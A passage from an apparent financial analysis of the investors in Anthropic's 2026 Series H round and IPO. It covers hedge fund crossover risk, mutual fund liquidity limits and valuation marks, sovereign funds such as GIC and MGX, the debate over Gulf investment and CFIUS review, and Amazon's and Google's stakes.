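Tiger Global changed its withdrawal terms to deal with this. It told investors in its hedge and long-only funds that if they left, it would move their share of the private investments to a separate account and cash it out later. It also cut its management fee by half a percentage point until December 2023, according to siliconindia's *Tiger Global hedge fund posts 52% this year*.

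The danger is greater because startups and listed technology shares tend to fall together. Hillenbrand and Stafford (2025), at Harvard Business School, modelled a startup as a series of options on a company that will list on Nasdaq if it succeeds. They found that a portfolio of startups behaves much like a Nasdaq investment made partly with borrowed money. Adding startups to a fund of technology stocks therefore adds to its existing bet on the sector, even if slow revaluations make the private holdings look steadier.

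Crossover funds pulled back for several years. The Wealth Advisor's *Hedge Fund Losses Hasten Tiger Global’s VC Transformation* reported that Tiger Global had moved towards younger startups, further from an IPO. The firm made only eight new investments from its private funds in 2024. In April 2025, PitchBook's *Hedge Funds* page reported that US crossover funds together were averaging just 170 venture deals a quarter. Many investors were still wary after the 2022 losses, according to Institutional Investor. In October 2025, *Hedge Funds Rekindle Appetite for Tech VC* (Taub, 2025) described Tiger Global, Coatue and others as slowly returning.

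By February 2026, Tiger Global had invested in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G, as had the hedge fund managers Appaloosa and Whale Rock, according to Institutional Investor.

Series H differed from the investments that trapped Tiger Global because Anthropic had large, fast-growing revenue and other investors were competing for its shares, which would have made a private sale easier. Still, a market fall could have delayed its IPO. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (2026) warned that a wider freeze would become more likely if SpaceX, which went public before Anthropic, fell below its IPO price.

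Suppose a Series H buyer expected to gain 41% if Anthropic went public within a year, as it did, and to mark its shares down by 50% otherwise. By this rough calculation, it would need about a 55% chance of an IPO within the year to break even. A fund prepared to hold a private company for several years could have accepted a lower chance, because a delay would have cost it less.

### Research on hedge funds in private companies

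*Exploration or Exploitation?*, a paper by the finance scholars George Aragon, Emma Li and Laura Lindsey, examines why hedge funds make venture investments. According to a summary by CAIA, a professional association for alternative investments, the paper found that hedge funds tend to choose industries in which they already own many listed shares and have beaten the market, and that they prefer mature companies that need little help from investors. Anthropic in 2026 fits this description well, at least for technology specialists such as Coatue and Altimeter.

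Companies with hedge fund backing were also more likely to go public or be acquired than those backed by independent venture firms. The paper interprets this as skill in picking companies. Some of the difference could instead come from timing, since a mature company is closer to an IPO whoever invests in it. Only a comparison between companies at the same stage would separate the two explanations. Either way, a hedge fund's presence is a mildly encouraging sign of an eventual exit, but it does not show that the IPO will come within months.

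The paper also found that hedge funds are most active in venture deals around market peaks. The surge of 2021 fits that pattern. The hedge funds' purchases of Anthropic shares in 2026 might too, but a peak can only be identified afterwards. For someone considering Anthropic's IPO, this is a reason for caution about the price, even if the hedge funds' participation makes the IPO more likely.

*Public Market Players in the Private World* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2021) studied IPO underpricing, the gap between the IPO price and the higher price at which the shares then trade, in companies where institutions that normally buy listed shares had already invested. Venture firms often want well-known analysts to cover a newly listed company, because the attention attracts buyers and makes the firms' remaining shares easier to sell. They may accept a lower IPO price to get that coverage. The paper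 found that earlier investment by institutions made venture firms less dependent on these analysts and reduced underpricing.

The venture firms in those companies also sold fewer shares in the IPO, and their later sales pushed the price down less. If the same applied at Anthropic, Lightspeed and General Catalyst would have gained from investing alongside Coatue and D1 and had less reason to sell at the first opportunity. But the comparison is limited, because Huang and colleagues studied US companies from 1980 to 2015, when IPOs were far smaller, and because analysts would have covered a company of Anthropic's size whoever its investors were.

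## Mutual fund managers and how they hold private shares

Four mutual fund managers invested in Series H: Capital Group, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Baillie Gifford. They already own large stakes in many listed companies, which makes them natural long-term holders of Anthropic after an IPO. Before an IPO, Anthropic shares are awkward for most of their funds to own, because savers can withdraw their money on any business day.

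### The four managers' stakes

Capital Group, the Los Angeles firm behind the American Funds, had the largest stake of any mutual fund manager, about $10 billion on 30 September 2026, according to *Which Funds Have the Largest Stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI* (Welch, 2026). Fidelity was second with roughly $5 billion. The article also gives a total of $6 billion for several managers, which must be an error, since the two largest stakes add up to about $15 billion.

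These figures are probably market values, not what the managers paid. Capital Group had not appeared on an Anthropic investor list before May. If it bought its whole stake in Series H, it paid between $6.4 billion and $10 billion, depending on how much it had since raised its valuation of the shares. That would be several times the $2 billion minimum reported for each of the four leads. Capital Group may also have bought shares from other holders, so its investment in the round could have been smaller.

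Fidelity started much earlier. *How Fidelity Built Its Anthropic Bet* (Welch, 2026) recounts that the firm bought its first shares in March 2024 from the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was the only asset manager in the March 2025 round. By the autumn of 2026, 50 Fidelity funds owned Anthropic shares, but only seven had more than 1% of their assets in the company. Fidelity Select Technology had the most, at 3.2%.

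T. Rowe Price appears twice on the May list because it has two advisers. T. Rowe Price Investment Management has done research and made decisions separately from T. Rowe Price Associates since 2022. The firm does not report individual private holdings to Morningstar, the data company that published Welch's figures, so its total stake is unclear. One of its funds, Blue Chip Growth, had 0.37% of its assets in Anthropic in June. Neither adviser was on the February list, but Anthropic had named both as Series F investors in September 2025, so Capital Group was the only mutual fund manager on the May list that was new to Anthropic.

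Baillie Gifford, an Edinburgh partnership, invested $1.5 billion over three rounds, beginning with Series F, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026), which retells a TechCrunch report. Lillian Li, who leads the firm's US growth investments, had studied Anthropic for nearly two years before the first purchase. The "15x" in the headline cannot apply to Baillie Gifford if it bought at the main round prices, because even its Series F shares had risen only about 5.9 times by the IPO. A gain of 15 times fits an investor who bought in Series E.

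### Daily withdrawals and the 15% limit

Most US mutual funds are open-ended, meaning savers buy shares from the fund and sell them back to it. At the end of each business day, the fund adds up its assets, subtracts its debts and divides the result by the number of its own shares. Savers who leave that day receive this price, and the fund must normally pay them within seven days. Unlisted holdings make it harder to set the price and pay savers, because they have no market price and the manager can't easily sell them to raise cash.

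The SEC limits the danger with its liquidity rule, Rule 22e-4, which bars a fund from buying an illiquid investment if the purchase would leave more than 15% of its net assets in such investments. An investment is illiquid if the fund does not reasonably expect to be able to sell it within seven calendar days, in current market conditions, without significantly changing its price. Shares in private companies almost always meet that definition.

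The limit applies when a fund buys shares, but the fund can cross it later without buying anything. Suppose a fund has 10% of its assets in private shares and savers withdraw a third of its money. If the manager pays them by selling listed shares, the private shares grow to 15% of the remaining assets. A fund that goes over the limit does not have to sell at once, but its manager must notify the fund's board and the SEC within one business day and explain to the board how the fund will get back under the limit.

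A single successful private company can use up the allowance. Fidelity's Contrafund, one of the largest actively managed funds in the United States, held about $3.1 billion of shares in the rocket company SpaceX at the end of October 2025, or 1.8% of its assets, according to Fidelity's *Portfolio Holdings Listing* (2025). By 12 June 2026, SpaceX had gone public and Contrafund held $11.8 billion of SpaceX shares under a 180-day lock-up, or 6.7% of the fund's assets. The fund could not sell those shares within a week, so they would normally have counted towards the 15%.

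Most funds stay well below the limit. On 28 February 2026, a Fidelity fund with $23.2 billion of net assets had 6.0% of them in restricted securities, mostly shares in private companies, according to its *Consolidated Quarterly Holdings Report* (2026). Anthropic accounted for less than 0.2%.

An IPO removes both difficulties once any lock-up ends. The shares then stop counting towards the limit, and the fund can keep them. If the whole company were sold for cash instead, the fund would lose a holding it might have wanted to keep for decades.

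### Baillie Gifford's investment trusts

Baillie Gifford also runs open-ended funds, but it holds much of its Anthropic stake through British investment trusts, which are companies listed on the London Stock Exchange that exist to own investments. A holder who wants to leave a trust sells their shares to another investor on the exchange, so the trust does not have to buy them back and its portfolio stays the same.

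This lets the manager hold private companies through a market fall without raising cash for withdrawals. The holders bear the cost instead, because if many want to sell at once, the trust's share price can drop well below the value of the investments behind each share. This gap is known as a discount.

The trusts have therefore made much larger bets than most mutual funds. Hedgeweek's *UK retail investors already own Anthropic, through investment trusts* reported that Anthropic made up 9% of Baillie Gifford US Growth Trust on 22 September, 8.3% of the Schiehallion Fund and 4% of Scottish Mortgage Investment Trust. A fourth trust, Monks, had 1.5% of its assets in Anthropic directly and about another 0.5% through its stake in Schiehallion. A US mutual fund with 9% of its assets in one private company would have used three fifths of its allowance. At least one American fund, the Tema Photonics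 & Optical ETF, had more than 9% of its assets in Anthropic.

Of the four managers, Baillie Gifford was therefore under the least pressure to see an IPO soon.

### How a fund values an unlisted share

A fund must value every holding each day, even if no one has traded it. When a share has no market price, US law requires the fund's board to determine a fair value in good faith. Boards usually give the work to the manager, who sets up a valuation committee separate from the people who picked the investment. The resulting estimate is the fund's fair-value mark.

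The committee normally starts from the price in the latest funding round. It may then adjust for the company's results, price changes at similar listed companies, and sales of shares between existing holders. If the company has several classes of preferred stock, the committee must also decide whether their different rights justify different values. Accountants classify these estimates as Level 3, the category for assets valued mainly with inputs outsiders cannot observe.

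Managers have a lot of freedom in valuing private shares, and *Why Seeking Anthropic Exposure Via a Fund or ETF Probably Isn’t Worth It* (Shannon, 2026) describes many of them as anchoring on the price from the most recent round. A committee that does so can defend its valuation because professional investors paid that price, but the price becomes a less reliable guide with every month that passes.

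The public can calculate a fund's marks from its filings by dividing the value of each holding by the number of shares. US funds report their complete holdings to the SEC every month on Form N-PORT, and the agency publishes the report for the last month of each quarter about 60 days after the quarter ends. Annual and semi-annual reports also list private holdings, often with the date and cost of each purchase.

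Some managers publish sooner than others. In 2015, when mutual funds were marking down several well-known startups, Fidelity already released its values monthly, while T. Rowe Price and The Hartford gave theirs only in periodic reports, according to Fortune (2015). According to its *Portfolio Holdings* page, T. Rowe Price now posts holdings 15 days after each quarter, but it may give the value of some securities without identifying them.

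### The funds' marks for Anthropic

The next table compares several managers' marks with the prices in the two 2026 rounds and the IPO. Shannon confirms that Anthropic split its stock ten for one, so all prices are per post-split share. A Series G share cost $25.91 and a Series H share $58.90.

| Date | Price or mark | Per share | Compared with Series G | Compared with Series H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
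| 30 October 2025 | Fidelity Contrafund | $14.10 | −46% | −76% |
| 12 February 2026 | *Series G price* | $25.91 | | −56% |
| 28 February | Fidelity fund, Series E and F shares | $25.91 | 0% | −56% |
| 28 May | *Series H price* | $58.90 | +127% | |
| 12 June | Fidelity Contrafund | $58.90 | +127% | 0% |
| 9 July | Fidelity Contrafund | $58.90 | +127% | 0% |
| 30 September | Franklin Templeton | $58.90 | +127% | 0% |
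| 30 September | Tema Electrification ETF | $85.10 | +228% | +44% |
| Latest before 9 November | Fidelity | About $82 | About +218% | About +40% |
| 30 October | T. Rowe Price | $91.65 | +254% | +56% |
| 18 November | *IPO price* | $83.00 | +220% | +41% |

Contrafund's listings give only dollar values, but dividing them by the latest round's share price gives exact round numbers of shares. The later Fidelity figure is less precise. It comes from Welch's report that Fidelity valued the whole company at roughly $1.35 trillion, 1.4 times the May valuation.

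Until at least July, an outsider could learn nothing from Fidelity's marks that Anthropic had not already announced. In October 2025, Fidelity's mark equalled the Series F price. It had moved to the Series G price by the end of February, about two weeks after that round, and to the Series H price by 12 June. Each Anthropic series has the same value in Fidelity's *Portfolio Holdings Listing* (2026) for 12 June and its *Portfolio Holdings Listing* (2026) for 9 July.

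In those two listings, Fidelity gave Series E, F and H shares the same value, even though a Series H holder would have been entitled to more than ten times as much as a Series E holder in a liquidation. Fidelity evidently thought a sale at a very low price was too unlikely to matter, or expected an IPO to eliminate the difference. This supports the earlier estimate that the preference added little to the value of a Series H share. In February, however, Fidelity had valued its Series D shares about 6% higher than its E and F shares, perhaps because each Series D share converted into slightly more than one common share.

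By the autumn, the managers disagreed about how much Anthropic was worth. On 30 September, Tema valued a share 44% higher than Franklin Templeton did on the same day. Franklin Templeton seems to have kept the May price. Tema and Fidelity had raised their valuations by 40% or more although Anthropic had not held another round, so they must have relied on something else, such as the company's growth, trades between shareholders or reports about the coming IPO.

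The higher marks were close to the offer price. Fidelity's was within about 1% of it and Tema's within 3%. T. Rowe Price's was 10% above it, but *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, only 3% below T. Rowe Price's mark.

The funds may not have worked out the value independently. Welch reported on 22 October that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion, and by early November the reported target was about $1.5 trillion. T. Rowe Price's committee, at least, could have taken the October report into account. The funds may also have influenced the target, because banks ask large fund managers what they would pay before pricing an IPO. The marks also reached the public late, and an outsider who read them in early November already had the S-1.

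### Research on mutual funds in private companies

Three academic finance papers examine mutual funds' investments in private companies, covering the contracts, the timing of the IPO and the quality of the funds' valuations.

In *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists?* (2021), Sergey Chernenko, Josh Lerner and Yao Zeng used contract terms from unicorns' certificates of incorporation to compare funding rounds that included mutual funds with rounds that did not. The rounds with mutual funds gave investors stronger redemption rights, which let them make the company buy back their shares after a certain date, and stronger IPO-related rights. They also gave investors less board representation. Funds whose savers moved money in and out less were more likely to invest in private companies.

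The pattern makes sense for a manager that has little experience of running startups and may need cash, because it has limited use for a board seat but a strong interest in being able to exit its investment. It is unclear whether Anthropic's mutual fund investors obtained such terms, but the company had little reason to grant them when investors were offering so much money.

*Mutual Fund Investments in Private Firms* (2020), by Sungjoung Kwon, Michelle Lowry and Yiming Qian, is evidence against reading a mutual fund's investment as a sign of an imminent IPO. Kwon, Lowry and Qian examined possible reasons for the growth of these investments over about twenty years, including the search for returns and IPO allocations, and companies' use of the money to delay going public. They estimated that mutual fund investment let companies stay private one to two years longer on average.

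That result is compatible with mutual funds buying shortly before IPOs. The funds prefer large, mature companies, which tend to be closer to listing than a typical startup, and their money then lets some of those companies delay going public. A company with a mutual fund among its investors is therefore probably mature enough to go public, but it also has less need to. With the $65 billion it raised, Anthropic could have postponed its IPO.

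The third paper, *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (2023), by Vikas Agarwal, Brad Barber and colleagues, compares the values that different fund families gave to the same private securities over time. On average, a family changed its valuation of a security only about every two and a half quarters. Families disagreed on valuations, which jumped when the company held a new round. Savers could therefore profit by buying into a fund just before a round and selling afterwards, at the expense of those who stayed.

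Anthropic's marks in 2026 fit most of this description. In Contrafund, though, the possible profit was tiny. The fund held about 807,000 pre-split Series E and F shares. If it had valued them at the Series G price until Series H, the new price would have added $266 million, or 0.15% of the fund. The risk is much greater in a concentrated fund. A fund with 4% of its assets in Anthropic would have gained about 5% from the same price change.

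### How much these managers depended on an IPO

A mutual fund has good reasons to want a private holding to go public, but it can wait a long time. Fidelity first invested in SpaceX in 2015 and was publishing valuations of its stake when the company was worth only about $15 billion, Lee reported in *SpaceX's Share Price Climbs Further*. SpaceX did not list until 2026. The Fidelity fund with $23.2 billion of assets still owned shares in the software company Databricks and the games company Epic Games in February 2026, at least five years after first buying them.

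Sometimes a fund waits because it has no good alternative. The same fund paid $13 million in 2021 for shares in GoBrands, which runs the delivery service Gopuff. By February 2026, it valued them at $1.8 million, and GoBrands was still private.

The investments were also small, which limits what an outsider could infer from them. Contrafund's Series H holding was worth $12.8 million, or 0.007% of its assets. A manager can buy that little without a firm view on when the company will list, because a delay of several years would hardly affect the fund. Other Fidelity funds may have bought more, but most of their positions were small too. The funds' presence in the round was better evidence of who would own Anthropic after an IPO than of when the IPO would happen.

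Capital Group's investment is harder to dismiss. Anthropic had not listed it as an investor before, and it co-led the round and may have put in more than any of the leads. A manager that invests mainly in listed companies would be less likely to do this if it expected Anthropic to stay private for years. But even $10 billion would be only about 0.3% of the more than $3 trillion that Capital Group manages. It also had $1.7 billion in OpenAI, which Hedgeweek reported was not expected to list until 2027 at the earliest.

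## Sovereign wealth funds

Sovereign wealth funds invest money for their states, usually from oil and gas sales, budget surpluses or foreign reserves. The state is normally the only client, and it can plan its withdrawals years ahead. The funds don't face daily withdrawals by savers, and most have no date by which they must return the money. Singapore's constitution, for example, lets the government spend up to half of the long-term real return it expects on its reserves, so the budget does not depend on when any single investment pays out.

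A government under financial pressure can still ask for its money back early. Saudi Arabia's central bank withdrew tens of billions of dollars from outside managers in 2015, after the oil price fell. But a large fund can usually meet such a request by selling bonds and listed shares, and keep its stakes in private companies.

Sovereign funds used to invest in private companies mainly through venture and private equity funds. Many now also buy shares directly, which avoids those funds' fees. Direct investing also suits their size, because a fund with hundreds of billions of dollars can put $1 billion into one company without taking much risk. But a fund that invests directly needs its own analysts. GIC has more than 2,300 staff in 11 cities, according to the copy of Anthropic's May announcement on GIC's website.

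### How GIC, Temasek and MGX differ

The May list includes three state-backed investors, two from Singapore and one from Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates.

| | GIC | Temasek | MGX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founded | 1981 | 1974 | 2024 |
| Owner or founders | Government of Singapore | Singapore's finance ministry | Abu Dhabi, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners |
| Whose money it invests | The state's reserves, which it manages but does not own | Its own | Its own and that of outside investors |
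| Purpose | To preserve and increase the reserves' buying power | To earn long-term returns as an active shareholder | To invest in AI, from chips and data centres to models |
| Rank in Series H | Co-lead | Significant investor | Significant investor |

GIC is the closest of the three to a textbook sovereign wealth fund. It spreads Singapore's reserves across shares, bonds and property around the world, and judges itself mainly on its returns over 20 years. Temasek is a holding company that began with the state's stakes in Singaporean businesses. It still owns large parts of Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS, alongside a global portfolio, and can also issue bonds. Temasek has not disclosed how much it invested in Anthropic. Forge also lists it as a Series G investor.

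MGX has a narrower purpose and closer political ties. Its founding partners were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an AI company. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes that MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and that MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

MGX is also the least typical of the three because it manages outside investors' money. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported that it raised nearly $50 billion from them for its first fund. Such investors normally expect their money back within a set period, so MGX may be less patient with this fund's investments than GIC is with Singapore's reserves.

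MGX ranked below GIC in the May announcement but probably owned more of Anthropic by November. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that a spokesperson put MGX's unrealised gain at about $20 billion after the first day of trading, when the shares closed at $97.17. At that price, MGX would have needed about 206 million shares to gain that much, even if it had paid nothing for them. GIC's reported stake, worth about $15 billion at the IPO price, comes to about 181 million shares.

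Series G cannot explain a gain of that size. MGX was discussing an investment of only hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), and $900 million invested at the Series G price would have gained about $2.5 billion. The gain most likely came from a much earlier purchase. In March 2024, a company owned by Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX at $30 each. Adjusted for the stock split, it bought about 167 million shares at $3, which had gained nearly $16 billion by the first close. If those shares passed to MGX, they would account for most of the $20 billion.

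### GIC's record and the fifteenfold claim

GIC studied Anthropic throughout 2024 but waited until Series F, in September 2025, to invest. Faisal recounts that Chris Emanuel, who heads GIC's technology investments, met Anthropic's chief financial officer in early 2025 and saw evidence that better models were attracting more business customers. GIC reportedly invested more than $4.5 billion across Series F, G and H, and owned about 1% of the company after the IPO.

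Faisal's figure of roughly 15 times cannot apply to GIC or Baillie Gifford, since both first invested in Series F. The table compares each split-adjusted share price with the $83 IPO price.

| Round | Post-money valuation | Price per share | Gain by the IPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series E, before GIC invested | $61.5 billion | $5.61 | 14.8 times |
| Series F | $183 billion | $14.10 | 5.9 times |
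| Series G | $380 billion | $25.91 | 3.2 times |
| Series H | $965 billion | $58.90 | 1.4 times |

The fifteenfold gain belongs to the venture firm Notable Capital, which invested in Series E. Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), an AI-written French summary of the same TechCrunch report, gives the figure for Notable alone. Faisal therefore probably applied it to GIC and Baillie Gifford by mistake.

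A better estimate for GIC is 3.3 times, based on the $15 billion value that EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg. That value is consistent with the reported 1% stake, since Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion at the IPO, including shares not yet issued.

If GIC spent $4.5 billion at the main round prices and ended up with $15 billion, no more than about $2.6 billion of its money went into Series H in May. A larger investment at $58.90 a share would have left it with too few shares to reach that total. At least nine tenths of its $10.5 billion gain therefore came from Series F and G. Investing directly also saved GIC about $2.1 billion in fees compared with using a fund manager who charged 20% of the profits.

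The day after trading began, Emanuel wrote that GIC invests "through the IPO and beyond" (Chong 2026, *‘IPO and beyond’*). That fits GIC's long horizon, but GIC risked little by saying so, because the first lock-up release was still weeks away and a large holder has no reason to announce that it plans to sell.

### The dispute over Gulf money

Anthropic was slower than its rivals to accept money from Gulf governments. The American Bazaar, citing CNBC, reported that it had declined Saudi money. Mubadala's company did buy Anthropic shares in 2024, but the money went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic did not depend on it.

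In July 2025, Amodei told staff in a Slack memo that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the memo and published parts of it. Amodei's main reason was competition. He estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion available to invest, and wrote that without this money it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He also argued that it was hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success.

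Amodei conceded that the investment would probably enrich dictators, and called this "a real downside". He also worried that the prospect of money in later rounds would give these governments some soft power over Anthropic. In response, he would accept only what he called a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", Benzinga reported. He saw a much greater danger in building large AI data centres in the Gulf, because that would put powerful computing hardware on the territory of authoritarian governments.

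Critics saw Anthropic as abandoning its principles once they became expensive. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the memo with the company's founding promise to develop AI responsibly. The Decoder compared it with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries. Amodei had expected the charge of hypocrisy and argued in the memo that a company can support a rule against a practice and still follow its competitors in that practice if nobody adopts the rule.

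The reply answers the charge of inconsistency better than the charge of dependence. A purely financial investor has no formal say, but a company that hopes to raise money from that investor next year has a reason to avoid offending it. Anthropic campaigns for strict limits on AI chip exports, an issue in which the UAE has a large interest.

Anthropic accepted Gulf money within two months of the memo. It named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) as a significant investor in Series F, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). QIA invested again in February 2026, in a round that MGX co-led. Both also invested in Series H. Anthropic left QIA off its May list of investors, but Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that the fund took part. MGX then bought more shares in the IPO.

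The sums make Amodei's case look weaker in hindsight. If MGX invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Series G, it supplied at most about 3% of the $30 billion. By May, Anthropic was turning investors away, so it could almost certainly have filled the round without MGX or QIA. It had less reason to expect that in July 2025, when its latest valuation was $61.5 billion. Its competitors were also taking Gulf money on a larger scale, and MGX later co-led a $122 billion round at OpenAI.

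### How US foreign-investment review treats a passive stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell.

CFIUS can always review a deal that would give a foreign investor control of a US business. Control has no fixed threshold, but a purchase of 10% or less of the voting shares is exempt if the investor is truly passive. GIC's stake of about 1% was far below that level. Even a larger holder would have struggled to control Anthropic, because a single share held by its founders carries 50.1% of the ordinary votes, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

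Congress extended the committee's powers in 2018 to some investments that give no control. They apply if the US company works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A leading AI developer could well qualify, especially if its technology is subject to export controls. Even then, CFIUS can review a minority stake only if it gives the investor at least one of three things:

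- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone to either
- a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares

Financial results do not count as technical information. GIC could therefore study Anthropic's confidential accounts before investing without triggering a review of the deal, though studying the design of its models would have triggered one.

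Under a stricter rule for foreign governments, an investor in which a foreign state owns 49% or more must generally notify CFIUS before taking 25% or more of the votes in a company of this sensitive kind. None of the three funds came close to 25%. A presidential memorandum of February 2025 also stated that the United States would continue to welcome passive investment from all foreign investors.

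The "purely financial" investment that Amodei described is thus roughly the kind that avoids review. A stake is not exempt just because it is small. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had pushed a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco to sell its shares in Rain AI, a small US chip startup. The fund had led a $25 million round in the company.

CFIUS is less suited to limiting the soft power that worried Amodei, because its rules for minority stakes depend on the rights an investor obtains. The IPO probably did more to reduce that influence, since Anthropic can now raise money from public shareholders if a state fund declines to invest.

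### Research on sovereign funds and direct investing

Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar examined whether political involvement affects what sovereign funds buy in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013). They collected 2,662 direct investments by 29 funds between 1984 and 2007, and recorded whether politicians or outside managers helped run each fund. They measured how expensive an investment was by the average ratio of share price to earnings in the company's industry.

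The funds were more likely to invest at home when domestic share prices were high, and abroad when foreign prices were high. Funds with politicians involved invested more at home and chose industries with higher price-to-earnings ratios, and those ratios fell over the following year. Funds that used outside managers chose industries with lower ratios, which then rose.

Because of its chairman, MGX is an obvious candidate for the politically run group, but Singaporean ministers also sit on GIC's board, and GIC's investment in Anthropic did well. The study is only a reason for caution about the price. It measured changes across whole industries, so it cannot show whether a fund overpaid for a particular company, and politically run funds may differ from others in ways the study could not measure.

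Lily Fang, Victoria Ivashina and Lerner asked whether large investors do better without fund managers in *The Disintermediation of Financial Markets* (2015). They obtained confidential records of about 390 direct investments that seven large institutions made over two decades. Some were solo deals, which the institution found and made itself. Others were co-investments, in which a private equity manager invited the institution to put extra money into a company alongside the manager's fund.

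Solo deals outperformed co-investments and a range of private equity benchmarks. They did best when the company was nearby or at a late stage, which made it easier for the investor to judge. Co-investments did poorly, apparently because managers offered institutions their largest deals, which were often too big for the fund alone. Reiner Braun, Tim Jenkinson and Christoph Schemmerl later tested this on a larger sample of about 1,000 co-investments. They found that the co-investments performed about as well as the managers' other deals before fees, and better after fees for an investor with a reasonably large portfolio of them.

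GIC's investment in Anthropic looks more like a solo deal, because GIC researched the late-stage company for more than a year, dealt directly with its management and helped lead a round. The size of Series H is a poor reason to suspect that insiders were passing on an unattractive deal, since Anthropic had more offers than it needed and every lead and co-lead except Capital Group already owned shares.

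### Patience, price and IPO timing

A fund that judges its returns over 20 years can invest in a company at a $965 billion valuation without expecting a quick profit at the IPO. Its investment is therefore weaker evidence about the likely offer price than one by a hedge fund that needs good results this year. GIC's purchase in May was still somewhat informative, because GIC had followed Anthropic for about two years and had already invested at less than a fifth of the new valuation.

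State investors also bring a political risk that most other investors do not. If relations between Washington and Abu Dhabi worsened, MGX might be unable to buy more shares, or might come under pressure to sell. Anthropic could withstand such pressure more easily as a listed company with many other shareholders.

Investment by sovereign wealth funds is very weak evidence of when a company will go public. GIC co-led a round at Databricks in December 2024, and MGX joined another in 2026 that valued the company, still private, at $190 billion. Varghese reported that OpenAI's $122 billion round was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, so MGX had invested in OpenAI six times without an IPO.

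## Cloud companies, chip makers, infrastructure managers and AI specialist funds

A hedge fund or sovereign wealth fund profits from Anthropic only if Anthropic's shares rise in value. Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic computing capacity, and they keep a fee when customers buy Claude through their cloud services. Either company could lose money on its Anthropic shares and still gain from this business, so it is harder to tell what they thought the shares were worth.

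Both companies also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's, so a stake partly compensates them if customers choose Claude. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). From January to September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue from customers who bought Claude through these three companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023.

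### What Amazon and Google agreed to invest

The table combines the terms in Anthropic's filings with press totals. Share counts and prices from here on are adjusted for the ten-for-one split.

| | Amazon | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invested before the IPO | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| Bought at the IPO | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Further financing available | Up to $15 billion | Up to $10 billion |
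| Main condition | Delivery of computing capacity | Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months |
| Cap on stake | 12% | 14.99% |
| Stake projected on 17 November | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Stake in the final prospectus | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | About $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

Amazon made two $5 billion purchases of Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026. The first, announced in April, was of Series G shares, so it does not count toward the May round. Amazon then bought $5 billion of Series H shares using part of a $20 billion financing facility, according to its second-quarter 10-Q, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

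Google probably supplied the other $10 billion of cloud money in Series H. It had committed up to $40 billion in total, according to Reuters in *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, carried by KSL. Google spent $10 billion of that on Series G shares, and $20 billion was still available on 30 June, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). That leaves $10 billion, which matches the amount missing from the Series H list.

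Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so the money would arrive at about the time Anthropic has to start paying for that capacity. Google can postpone its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has historically exceeded. Google's money is therefore a slightly better sign that Anthropic has paying customers. Rijo reported that Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and the amounts of capacity, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding either set of conditions is.

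Both agreements allowed for an IPO and predated Series H. Google's March agreement let it buy up to $10 billion of shares at the IPO price, though the public learned this only in October. Amazon publicly disclosed on 30 April, a month before the round, that its facility would expire 30 months after a "liquidity event" such as an IPO. But the clause set no date for an IPO, and a company signing a multi-year financing agreement would sensibly include such a clause anyway.

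### Amazon's 12% cap and its 14.6% stake

Amazon and Google can each waive the cap on their own stake. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon chose not to, yet Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering. The most likely explanation is that the cap and the 14.6% figure use different share counts.

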